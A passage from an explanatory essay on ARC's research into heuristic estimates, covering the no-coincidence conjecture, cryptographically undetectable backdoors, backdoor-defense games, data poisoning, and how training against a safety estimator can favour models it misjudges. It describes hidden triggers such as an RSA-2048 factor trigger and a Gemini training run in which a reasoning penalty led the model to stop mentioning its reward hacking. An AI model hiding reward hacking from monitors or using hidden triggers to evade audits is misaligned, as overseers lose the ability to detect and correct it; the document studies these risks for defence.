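ARC had also tried a version about triangles in random networks of points. If each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability 1/100, three groups of 10,000 points typically form about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. A fast verifier given a short explanation can recognize such cases, but the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the reason it can as uninteresting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these problems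 weren't rich enough to test the principle and moved on to circuits.

### Why 99% and not 100%

The conjecture's 99% condition makes it much weaker than a claim about proofs. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a circuit satisfies P is a coNP question, because a single input that breaks the rule proves that the answer is no.

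ARC shows that this question is as hard as any in coNP by turning a logic puzzle into a reversible circuit. The circuit takes three blocks of n bits as input, x, y and z. If x solves the puzzle, the circuit leaves the input unchanged. Otherwise it flips every bit of z. So when z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros only if x is a solution, and P holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

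If V had to reject every circuit that fails P, the explanations it accepts would be short proofs that such puzzles have no solution, so NP would equal coNP. ARC and most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different.

Rejecting 99% of random circuits is easier because most random objects look random. Hilton gives the example of a long random string of bits, which almost certainly has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, although it could be all zeros. Similarly, V could start by counting the gates of each type in a circuit. If the proportions were far from those of a typical random circuit, V could immediately accept the circuit as possibly structured.

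The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. One of the conjecture's proponents suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small fraction of random circuits, and chose 99% to avoid specifying how that fraction depends on V's running time and the length of π.

### A verifier that accepts false claims

Because V is allowed to accept structured circuits, its acceptance is weaker than a proof. Suppose a reversible circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. When the last n input bits are zeros, there are 2ⁿ ways to fill the middle n bits, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

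V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that satisfy P. The only structure π can describe is that the first n bits don't change, and this is equally true of the other 63%. So V will also accept those, even though they don't satisfy P. ARC acknowledges that this is inevitable.

The conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits, and trained networks aren't random. V could satisfy the conjecture and still accept a false claim about every network anyone has trained. This is a serious limitation for a safety certificate, because a regulator can't use the 99% figure to judge how reliable V is on the networks companies submit.

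In the example, a heuristic estimator would return 37%, whereas V only accepts. ARC's plan needs estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, so a verifier that met the conjecture's conditions would not be enough. ARC describes finding such a V as only a step toward formalizing heuristic arguments, and notes that V's explanations might not describe a circuit's structure in any natural way.

A 2025 follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows how to reduce V's mistakes on random circuits. Suppose V accepts C. Whether this is a mistake is an NP question, so we can translate it into another circuit, f(C), which fails P exactly when V was wrong about C. We then require V to accept f(C) as well. If C satisfies P, so does f(C), and V will accept both when given the right explanations. If C fails P, so does f(C), and V may reject f(C) even though it accepted C.

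The follow-up assumes that V catches some fixed share of the remaining mistakes each round. If that share is at least a tenth, 22 rounds cut the error rate from 1% to below 0.1%. But the structure in C that caused V's mistake might survive the translation and cause another. The follow-up suggests that translating through a standard logic puzzle would probably remove this structure. Hilton considered the stronger conjecture plausible but saw no clear reason to believe that V catches a fixed share each round.

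The method's limits on V's running time and the length of π can also grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. If these limits grew slowly enough, V could eliminate its mistakes, since there are only finitely many circuits of each size, and NP would equal coNP. In any case, the lower error rate would still apply only to random circuits.

### From circuits to neural networks

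Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They need random networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs, because otherwise a pattern in the outputs might not be surprising.

Whether a very wide, deep random network behaves this way depends on its activation function σ, such as ReLU. Suppose a network's responses to two inputs are uncorrelated at one layer. With the weights scaled to keep the signal's size steady, their correlation at the next layer is

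E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²]

where z follows a standard bell curve. For ReLU, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. Later layers raise it to 0.49, then 0.60, and eventually close to 1, so a deep ReLU network responds to different inputs in nearly the same way. If we subtract about 0.4 from ReLU's output so that its average is zero, the correlations shrink instead. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and approaches 0.

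Dunbar and Aaronson use a standard approximation for wide networks to prove that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. The function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1, also meets both conditions. Their version of the conjecture therefore uses random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ input vectors of 1s and −1s produces an output whose n numbers are all negative.

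As stated, this property isn't rare. A random output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one all-negative output across the 2ⁿ inputs, and about 37% of random networks would have none. V can't accept all of those networks and still reject 99% of random networks. The obvious repair is to look for outputs where only a fixed half of the coordinates must be negative. With n = 20, we would then expect 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴ if the outputs were independent.

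But they are only nearly independent. For reversible circuits, mathematicians have proved that the remaining dependence is exponentially small, while Dunbar and Aaronson's result shows only that it shrinks in proportion to a power of the width. Even a small dependence could be much larger than e⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the true probability might be far higher than the calculated one. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

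A commenter on ARC's post sketched a version for transformers that was meant to be closer to what ARC needs. The surprising property is that a transformer predicts text from some random process well on average. V should accept every transformer with this property, given the right explanation, and reject 99% of random transformers. The commenter argues that V can't succeed just by running a few tests, since a few bad predictions don't refute a claim about an average. But a larger sample estimates an average well, and random transformers predict badly, so V could probably tell the two kinds of transformer apart by testing. ARC's first version had the same problem.

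Nobody knows what form π should take for a trained network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC's best guess in 2026 was some kind of compression. For example, a short program can completely describe AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, because the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. But that program takes a very long time to run, so the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

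A training recipe of this kind would show that the network isn't random, which might be enough for V, but an auditor would still need to know what the network does. Another commenter raised a similar worry about a network that works mostly by looking up compressed facts from its training data. Listing those facts might explain the network's accuracy without ruling out that the facts combine dangerously.

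### Can a coincidence have no reason?

An ARC researcher who discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science reports that many researchers in the field think it is false. Commenters on the post gave several reasons to doubt it.

One objection to the principle that every surprising behavior has a short explanation is that some mathematical patterns hold for an enormous range of numbers before they break, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. It would be odd if no pattern ever held over such a range without a short proof of why. ARC replies that the explanation can be a heuristic argument, so the lack of a proof doesn't refute the principle. One commenter suggested that the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, may be true by coincidence, because large even numbers have so many chances to be such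 a sum. But ARC would count those many chances as the explanation.

Another objection draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that running a program is often the quickest way to find out what it does. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation. Hilton accepts that such facts exist but doesn't consider them outrageous. Ten bits can describe 1,024 different programs. If each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, we should expect about ten to do it for no special reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely to expect, given the number of opportunities for it to occur. ARC chose P to be so unlikely that we shouldn't expect even one case by chance.

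The critic was not persuaded, and replied that any formal system for heuristic arguments will have gaps like those Kurt Gödel found in formal proof, where some true statements cannot be proved. Someone could presumably build a circuit that satisfies P only because one of those statements is true.

ARC's conjecture is partly protected against this because V doesn't have to confirm that P holds. An explanation could describe how the circuit works, and V could accept it because a random circuit wouldn't look like that. This is a good defense of the conjecture, but it depends on the same loose standard that makes V a poor certificate. The more often V accepts surprising circuits without establishing that P holds, the less evidence its acceptance gives for P.

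ARC generated small reversible circuits that satisfy P and found that it was always easy to see why they satisfy it. However, a circuit with few gates leaves little room for a complicated reason, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

### Why it is hard to settle

In the autumn of 2026, AI models settled several major conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a November proof that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage on most inputs for a broad class of yes-or-no problems. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, on the same day, that VP and VNP are different,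 which means that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

The no-coincidence conjecture still appears to be open, and there are reasons to expect it to stay open longer. If NP equaled coNP, a suitable V would automatically exist, so disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Here P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, not the property P(C). P ≠ NP is the most famous open question in the field. The result about VP and VNP is an algebraic analogue that researchers have long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

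The conjecture may be just as hard to prove. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so it could not be proved or refuted from them. A proof would have to rule out every circuit that satisfies P by chance. ARC considers such circuits extremely unlikely but expects that nobody can prove there are none. ARC still thinks researchers could find a particular V that probably works, even if they could never prove it.

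A proof that every circuit in some family satisfies P would not be enough to refute the conjecture either. As one commenter noted, that proof would have a fixed length, so it could serve as the explanation for every circuit in the family. A refutation would have to show that V fails on some circuit without supplying a general proof that such circuits satisfy P.

The conjecture could also be true for a trivial reason, as the triangle version was. ARC admits that some clever use of sampling might meet its conditions, and says it would then revise them. ARC thinks an uninteresting proof is more likely than an uninteresting refutation.

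The counterexample that Hilton and colleagues reported in December 2026 concerns whether estimates can beat sampling, so it doesn't settle whether every surprising behavior has a short explanation.

ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction if someone refutes the no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit that satisfies P. A few exceptions of each size could be enough to refute it, and training might never produce anything like them.

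Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a short explanation exists. V could check the explanation quickly, but finding it might take more computation than anyone has, especially if someone built the network to hide it.

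## Undetectable backdoors as a limit on certification

Cryptography can make some facts about a neural network practically impossible to find, even for someone who has all of its weights. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved this for backdoors in classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. Suppose a bank pays another company to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. If the company plants a backdoor, anyone with the backdoor's secret key can get any application approved by changing it slightly.

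A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A black-box tester sees only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, while a white-box tester also sees the weights. The 2022 theorems cover both:

| Tester | Networks covered | Assumption |
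|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine neurons | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Faint, sparse patterns are hard to find in random data |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that all cryptographic protocols rely on such functions, so black-box undetectable backdoors are possible if any cryptography is. The existence of one-way functions is still an assumption, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions.

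Someone who reads the weights might notice a black-box undetectable backdoor, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. With a white-box undetectable backdoor, even the weights look normal, but the white-box theorems cover only simple networks whose hidden-layer weights keep their random starting values. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, which might erase anything a trainer had hidden in the starting weights. Later work extends white-box undetectability to some language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes that work's methods as far from practical.

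### Why certifiers fail on honest networks too

These theorems also limit what anyone can prove about networks that have no backdoor. A robustness certificate is a sound proof that no small change to a given input alters the network's label. No such proof exists for a backdoored network, because every input has a nearby one that gets a different label.

Suppose an efficient program could find robustness proofs for 30% of honestly trained networks. We could test a network from an unknown source by running the program and checking any proof it returned. 30% of honestly trained networks would pass this test, but no backdoored network would, because backdoored networks aren't robust.

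This would be an efficient test for backdoors, which white-box undetectability rules out. The program therefore can't exist. Once the networks are large enough, any efficient program of this kind must fail on nearly all honest networks, even if they are perfectly robust. A cleverer verifier or an AI model that searched for proofs wouldn't help, because the argument covers every efficient way of finding proofs.

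The argument is less interesting if the honest networks aren't robust either, which may be true of the networks in the lattice-based theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (small input changes that alter the label) than the key provides. The same attack must also work on honest networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect backdoors. Verifiers would then fail to certify these networks mainly because the robustness claim is false.

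The black-box theorem avoids this problem because it covers any classifier, including truly robust ones. It implies that no efficient certifier can soundly establish that a network is robust just by querying it. A certifier that reads the weights might still succeed.

Bogdanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about deep networks. It requires that:

- the first layer has random weights that training never changes, and compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m
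- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by much
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor in these networks lets its owner take any input and find a distant one for which the network's output is almost the same. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage over guessing, roughly √(m/n). That is about 1% if the first layer compresses a million numbers into 100. Every backdoored network contains these pairs, so about 99% of honest networks must contain them too. Otherwise, the tester could tell the two kinds apart by searching for pairs. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in knowing how to find them. A certificate that no such pairs exist would be false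 for almost every honest network.

### What certifiers can still do

The argument from undetectability limits how easily anyone can find a proof, but a proof may still exist. For a robust network with finitely many inputs, an exhaustive check is a valid proof, however slow. A trainer could also choose a method that produces a network and a proof together. The theorems don't rule this out, because each white-box theorem covers only networks trained in a particular way.

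These results also do not conflict with the thousands of proofs in the 2026 verification competition. The competition's networks are outside the classes that the white-box theorems cover, and cryptographic hardness implies little about very small problems.

Certifiers may also do better if they can watch training. In the white-box theorems, a dishonest trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. A client could supply the data, verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, and still receive a backdoored network. To prevent this, the client would also have to verify that the numbers were random. ARC's plan to build an explanation during training would also give a certifier more information than the finished weights alone.

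A user can also change the network instead of certifying it. The 2022 team showed that a user can replace the network's output on an input with its average output on random points nearby. This average can't differ much between two very close inputs, however the original network behaves, so the user gets a robustness guarantee without looking for a backdoor. The guarantee covers only changes to the input that are much smaller than the area averaged over, and the averaging can make the network less accurate.

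A robust answer can also be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt the network's outputs on every point around a chosen input. The average output over those points will then be stable but wrong. The corruption might affect so few inputs that the network's overall accuracy doesn't noticeably change.

### What a heuristic estimate would show

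The theorems limit certificates about average behavior less, because a random input almost never contains the secret trigger. If a random input activates a backdoor with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, then at a billion random queries a day, the first activation would take about 10²⁷ years on average. A proof that the network makes mistakes on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs could therefore be valid with or without the backdoor.

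A heuristic estimator might calculate the backdoor's activation rate correctly. Suppose it identifies from the weights that an input must satisfy 128 conditions to activate the backdoor, each with probability 1/2, and detects no relation between them. It would then return 2⁻¹²⁸.

But someone who holds the key can activate the backdoor every time, so the network is unsafe even though the estimate is correct for random inputs. If one query in a million comes from a key holder, the backdoor activates at least that often, which is about 10³² times the estimated rate. The mistake is in the input distribution D, which doesn't include the key holder's inputs. Without the key, a certifier has no practical way to produce examples of them.

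The estimator might still indicate that triggers exist, even though nobody could find one. ARC's researchers used the same reasoning to estimate whether some input makes SHA-256 output all zeros, without finding such an input. If the network's inputs are 1,000 bits long, the expected number of triggers is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁸⁷². An estimator that detected the 128 conditions could therefore classify the network as unsafe in the worst case, which would be an advantage over testing.

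Certification by heuristic estimate wouldn't work against a white-box undetectable backdoor, because any efficient estimator has to return nearly the same distribution of estimates for honest and backdoored networks. Otherwise, the estimates could be used to detect the backdoor. So if the honest networks are robust, an estimator that correctly rates them as robust will also wrongly rate the backdoored networks as robust.

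If the explanation π included the key, the estimator could compute which inputs activate the backdoor and correct its estimate. Undetectable backdoors are therefore consistent with ARC's belief that every surprising behavior has a short explanation, but finding that explanation may be infeasible.

### The backdoor-defense game

Even if nobody can tell that a network has a backdoor, a monitor might still recognize a trigger when one arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game is played with a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that a certain kind of network can compute.

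1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x* but agree with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function it receives. The main restriction on the attacker is that it must choose f before learning the trigger, which is random.

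This matters, for example, for the class of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew x* in advance, f could return 1 only on x*, and f* could return 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an input on which it returns 0, so the defender could only guess whether the function was f or f*.

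When the trigger is random, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that return 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise have VC dimension 1. They can give a single number either value, but they can't give 1 to a number and 0 to a larger one.

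If the VC dimension is d, the best possible defender with unlimited computing power wins with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. So the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If it isn't, the attacker can choose d inputs on which every pattern is possible and change f only on the trigger. The changed pattern looks just as normal as the original.

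The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from random inputs labeled by the suspect function, predict the given input's label, and check whether the function gives that label. The sample has to be small enough that it probably misses the inputs whose labels the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs, and the defender would win at least 98.5% of the time.

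Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in principle. This defender would almost certainly catch a backdoor that affects 2⁻¹²⁸ of inputs, even in a class with a VC dimension of a trillion. But the strategy takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to efficient strategies. If an efficient program can learn any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that program to relearn the function, so an efficient defense exists. The converse is false in general, but their counterexample is artificial.

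"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The backdoor in the proof changes the output on only one input. The difficulty is entirely computational, since a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always catch the backdoor.

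### Detecting a trigger from the mechanism

Defense can be much easier than learning when a function's structure is simple. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues defend a tree just by counting the tests it applies to the given input.

Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and inputs are uniformly random. A leaf reached after 30 or more questions receives at most 2⁻³⁰ of inputs, so fewer than one random input in a million gets that deep. If a backdoor changes at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, the trigger must reach a depth of at least 30 in either the original tree or the backdoored one, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on more inputs than that. The trigger was random, so it is very unlikely to get that deep in the original tree and very probably does in the backdoored one. The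 defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a depth of 30, with an error rate below one in a million.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function computes its answer on one input, without running the function on any others. ARC similarly hopes to notice when a network produces an output for an unusual reason.

Looking for unusual activity doesn't always expose a backdoor, though. ARC's Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on exactly one input, the trigger, yet no gate in it ever behaves unusually, because every combination of values that can reach a gate does so on at least an eighth of random inputs. The formula has an equivalent form in which one part is true almost only on the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to spot. A defense for such formulas might first have to find the right way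 to rewrite them.

Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that deceptive models were part of the motivation for the game, but that the theorems show only a limited amount about them because the analogy is imperfect. A deceptive model doesn't have to work with a randomly chosen trigger. Defenses that relearn the function are also less reassuring against deceptive models, because a similar learning process may have produced the deception. Mechanistic defenses might apply better to deceptive models, but there are few examples so far.

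### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Zamir compared defenses that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you know they are there. Goldwasser and colleagues developed the idea into a formal theory.

Their starting point is a trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, we pick a random number u and use the program to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. We repeat this with new values of u and take the most common answer, which is almost certain to be right. This works even if the program's direct answer for x + y is always wrong.

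A similar method works for a network that predicts a quantity that is nearly a linear function of n input numbers. To estimate the value at an input x*, the user picks two random points on a line with x*, runs the network on both, and extrapolates to x*. The user repeats this and takes the median. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the points so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. An attacker can't corrupt the network's outputs on many ordinary inputs without making it visibly inaccurate, so most of the extrapolations will be sound, even if the attacker chose x*.

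The number of runs doesn't depend on n, and the user needs no correctly labeled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least about n of them. But extrapolation magnifies errors, so to guarantee an answer within 0.1 when n is 100, the basic method needs a network accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this problem somewhat for data with harmless random noise, and extend the method to polynomials, where the errors can grow much faster.

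They also have a method that produces an entire clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In each case, security means that the result is essentially the same as one from a clean source that the attacker can't influence. The result may still contain errors, but the attacker can't choose where they occur.

These guarantees don't require the user to trust the supplied network, and the user can check its average accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples. But the user has to assume that the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to questions people ask a chatbot follow such a pattern, so the method is a long way from protecting a language model.

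The extrapolation method computes after the input arrives, which can be an advantage. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study adversarial inputs in general instead of planted backdoors. They construct a task with many valid answers and show, under several cryptographic assumptions, that no defender with a given training budget can publish a fixed model that withstands attack. A defender with about the same training budget can succeed by also computing after seeing the attacker's inputs. A robustness certificate for the fixed model would therefore be false, although one for the whole system, including the extra computation, might be true.

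### When the attacker controls only the data

All the undetectable backdoors above require someone to tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers can only poison the training data by adding bad examples to it. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same cryptographic protection.

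The network has to learn the trigger rule from labeled examples. If training can learn the rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on only one of the numbers, the attackers' models learned it from 10,000 poisoned triggers and applied it to new lists with 86–94% accuracy. The defenders' models recovered the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was a cryptographically hard function of all 16 numbers, both sides scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

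The defender still has to get labeled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest part. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the backdoored model. The resulting examples were good enough to recover the rule for sets of up to eight strings. With ten strings, most attempts failed to recover it accurately from 10,000 examples.

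Kaneko's theorem is useful to a company that trains its own model on data from the internet, but not to a customer who buys a finished model from a dishonest trainer, because the trainer can tamper with the weights directly.

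## Whether a deceptive or adversarially trained model could exploit heuristic estimates

A backdoor needs an attacker, but ordinary training can also produce a network that an estimator gets wrong. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimate would then be a target, which training could reach by making the model safer or by making the estimator wrong. ARC has to guard against four problems:

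- Training may find weights on which the estimator errs.
- Someone may supply a biased explanation, which points out only the structure that makes the network look safe.
- The model may misbehave only under a condition that testers can't produce.
- The model may fool the catastrophe detector, so that an accurate estimate measures the wrong thing.

### Training against an estimate

Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions, A and B, to hold at once, and the estimator treats them as independent. Training could produce either of two networks. In the first, A and B are independent and each has probability 10%, so the true risk and the estimate are both 1%. In the second, A and B always occur together, with probability 5%, so the true risk is 5%, but the estimate is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

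Training against the estimate would select the network in which A and B occur together, even though it is five times as dangerous. This doesn't require any intent on the model's part, because gradient descent makes whatever changes to the weights lower the estimate, whether they reduce the risk or increase the estimator's error. An explanation that included the link between A and B would correct the estimate to 5%, but training would then favor networks with links that the explanation still missed.

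Even random errors in the estimates can cause trouble. Suppose developers compare 1,000 networks with the same true risk, and each estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The network with the lowest estimate will look about nine times safer than it is. Matolcsi calls this danger "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimize for it.

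Sampling is less vulnerable to exploitation than heuristic estimates are, because developers can draw fresh inputs at every training step, and no choice of weights can bias an estimate made from fresh samples.

Google saw a similar effect with a different kind of monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.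 In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The analogy is limited because Google's penalty acted on what the model wrote, which a model can change without changing what it does. A heuristic estimate comes from the weights that produce the behavior, so it should be harder to lower without changing the behavior, though the example with A and B shows that this is still possible.

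ARC wants to replace ordinary training with gradient descent on an estimate of the average loss, which it calls mechanistic training. This is attractive because ordinary training learns nothing from events it never samples. Suppose an event has probability one in a billion and a loss of one million, which adds 0.001 to the average loss. A training run of 100 million inputs has about a 90% chance of never including it. If an estimator could work out from the weights how the event could happen, training on its estimate could make the event less likely. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts that models trained this way will generalize very differently from ordinarily trained ones, because mechanistic estimates make different kinds of errors from sampling.

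ARC's only proof of concept for mechanistic training so far is a small network that it trained to imitate a random one, and the process was less efficient than ordinary training. Mechanistic training depends on solving the problem of the estimator's errors, because it puts as much optimization pressure as possible on the estimate.

### An explainer that watches training

ARC's main answer is its plan to build the explanation π while the network trains. ARC has a version of the matching sampling principle for this, which it calls "train and explain". The original principle says only that a good π exists, which doesn't help anyone find it. The new version uses two algorithms:

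- The training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the choice of data at each step.
- The explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), in time at most proportional to T's.

The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G such that, for every T, some E makes G accurate. As before, G must be mechanistic and take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, for every error tolerance ε. If c is the randomly chosen context, the accuracy condition is:

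average of (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − true average output)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

Both outer averages run over the seeds s and the contexts c. Because E receives the seed, it can follow the whole training run. If E takes as long as T, explaining the model doubles the compute needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

ARC believes an explainer has to follow the training process because the finished weights may be too hard to interpret on their own. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that analyzing a network obfuscated this way would be hopeless in the worst case. During training, however, each fact the model learns could also be added to π. Suppose the model discovers a chemical that improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer. The estimator would also have the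 information about the ozone layer, so it could identify a plan to use the chemical as dangerous. *A Mike's-Eye View* grants that this "very loosely" resembles training a second model known to be honest.

The account also gives a reason, so far only intuitive, why a mechanistic estimator might resist deception. Deception depends on how neurons interact, so a single neuron can't be deceptive, and checking neurons one at a time would fail. ARC therefore wants to break the network into pieces that are simple and can't combine to produce deception, and many of its algorithms add up terms that ARC has no reason to think are correlated.

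Nobody has proved the train-and-explain principle for fully trained networks, and even if it is true, its accuracy condition is too weak for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹², and G has enough time for a million runs. The condition allows a typical error of about 10⁻⁹, so an estimate of zero would easily satisfy it. For such cases, ARC relies on its further hope that G will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks.

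The condition also averages over training runs. If one run in 1,000 produced a deceptive model, G's error on that run could be about 32 times the usual limit without violating the condition, provided G was accurate on the others.

The principle implies that a suitable E exists for any T, but E is chosen after T is specified. In ARC's plan, the training algorithm uses the estimates, so T already contains an explainer. The principle then implies that some explainer would be accurate for that run, but not that the one inside T would be. To rule out the problem with A and B, ARC would need an explainer that stays accurate while training optimizes against its explanations.

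### Explanations that nobody checks

Unlike a proof checker, G doesn't have to check the argument it receives. ARC considers this acceptable when E observes training, partly because the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. A separate check would not strengthen that guarantee.

ARC's other reason is that some true explanations have no short proof. Suppose T draws 1,000 random circuits, whose average outputs vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and keeps the one with the highest average. That average will be about 53%. E has access to T's selection process and can describe it in π, but nothing in the circuit's structure shows that it was selected this way, so G has to rely on E's description without being able to check it.

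ARC considered a version in which G can verify π, but G would have to run longer by a factor of the number of weights. Choosing the most extreme of 2ᵏ random functions can shift an average by roughly √k standard deviations, and G needs about k times as many runs to compensate. For a network with a trillion weights, that could mean a trillion times as much computation, which ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to carry out.

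These reasons apply when developers run E honestly, but not when a regulator receives a finished network and an explanation from a company that wants approval, or from an AI model that wrote the explanation. As in the example of the sum of 1s and −1s, someone can push G's estimate far from the right answer by selecting which true facts to give it. Since samples can't expose errors about rare catastrophes, the regulator would have to supervise the training run or repeat E's work, which could take about as much computation as the training did.

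ARC's plan to learn about inputs from samples also assumes that nobody has tampered with the data, and *A Mike's-Eye View* notes data poisoning as an exception.

### A trigger that testers can't produce

The model in Christiano's example behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. It can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, so it doesn't have to contain them itself.

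If D includes randomly chosen primes of the right length, the chance that one of them is a factor is roughly 10⁻³⁰⁵. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so even a correct estimate would provide no training signal.

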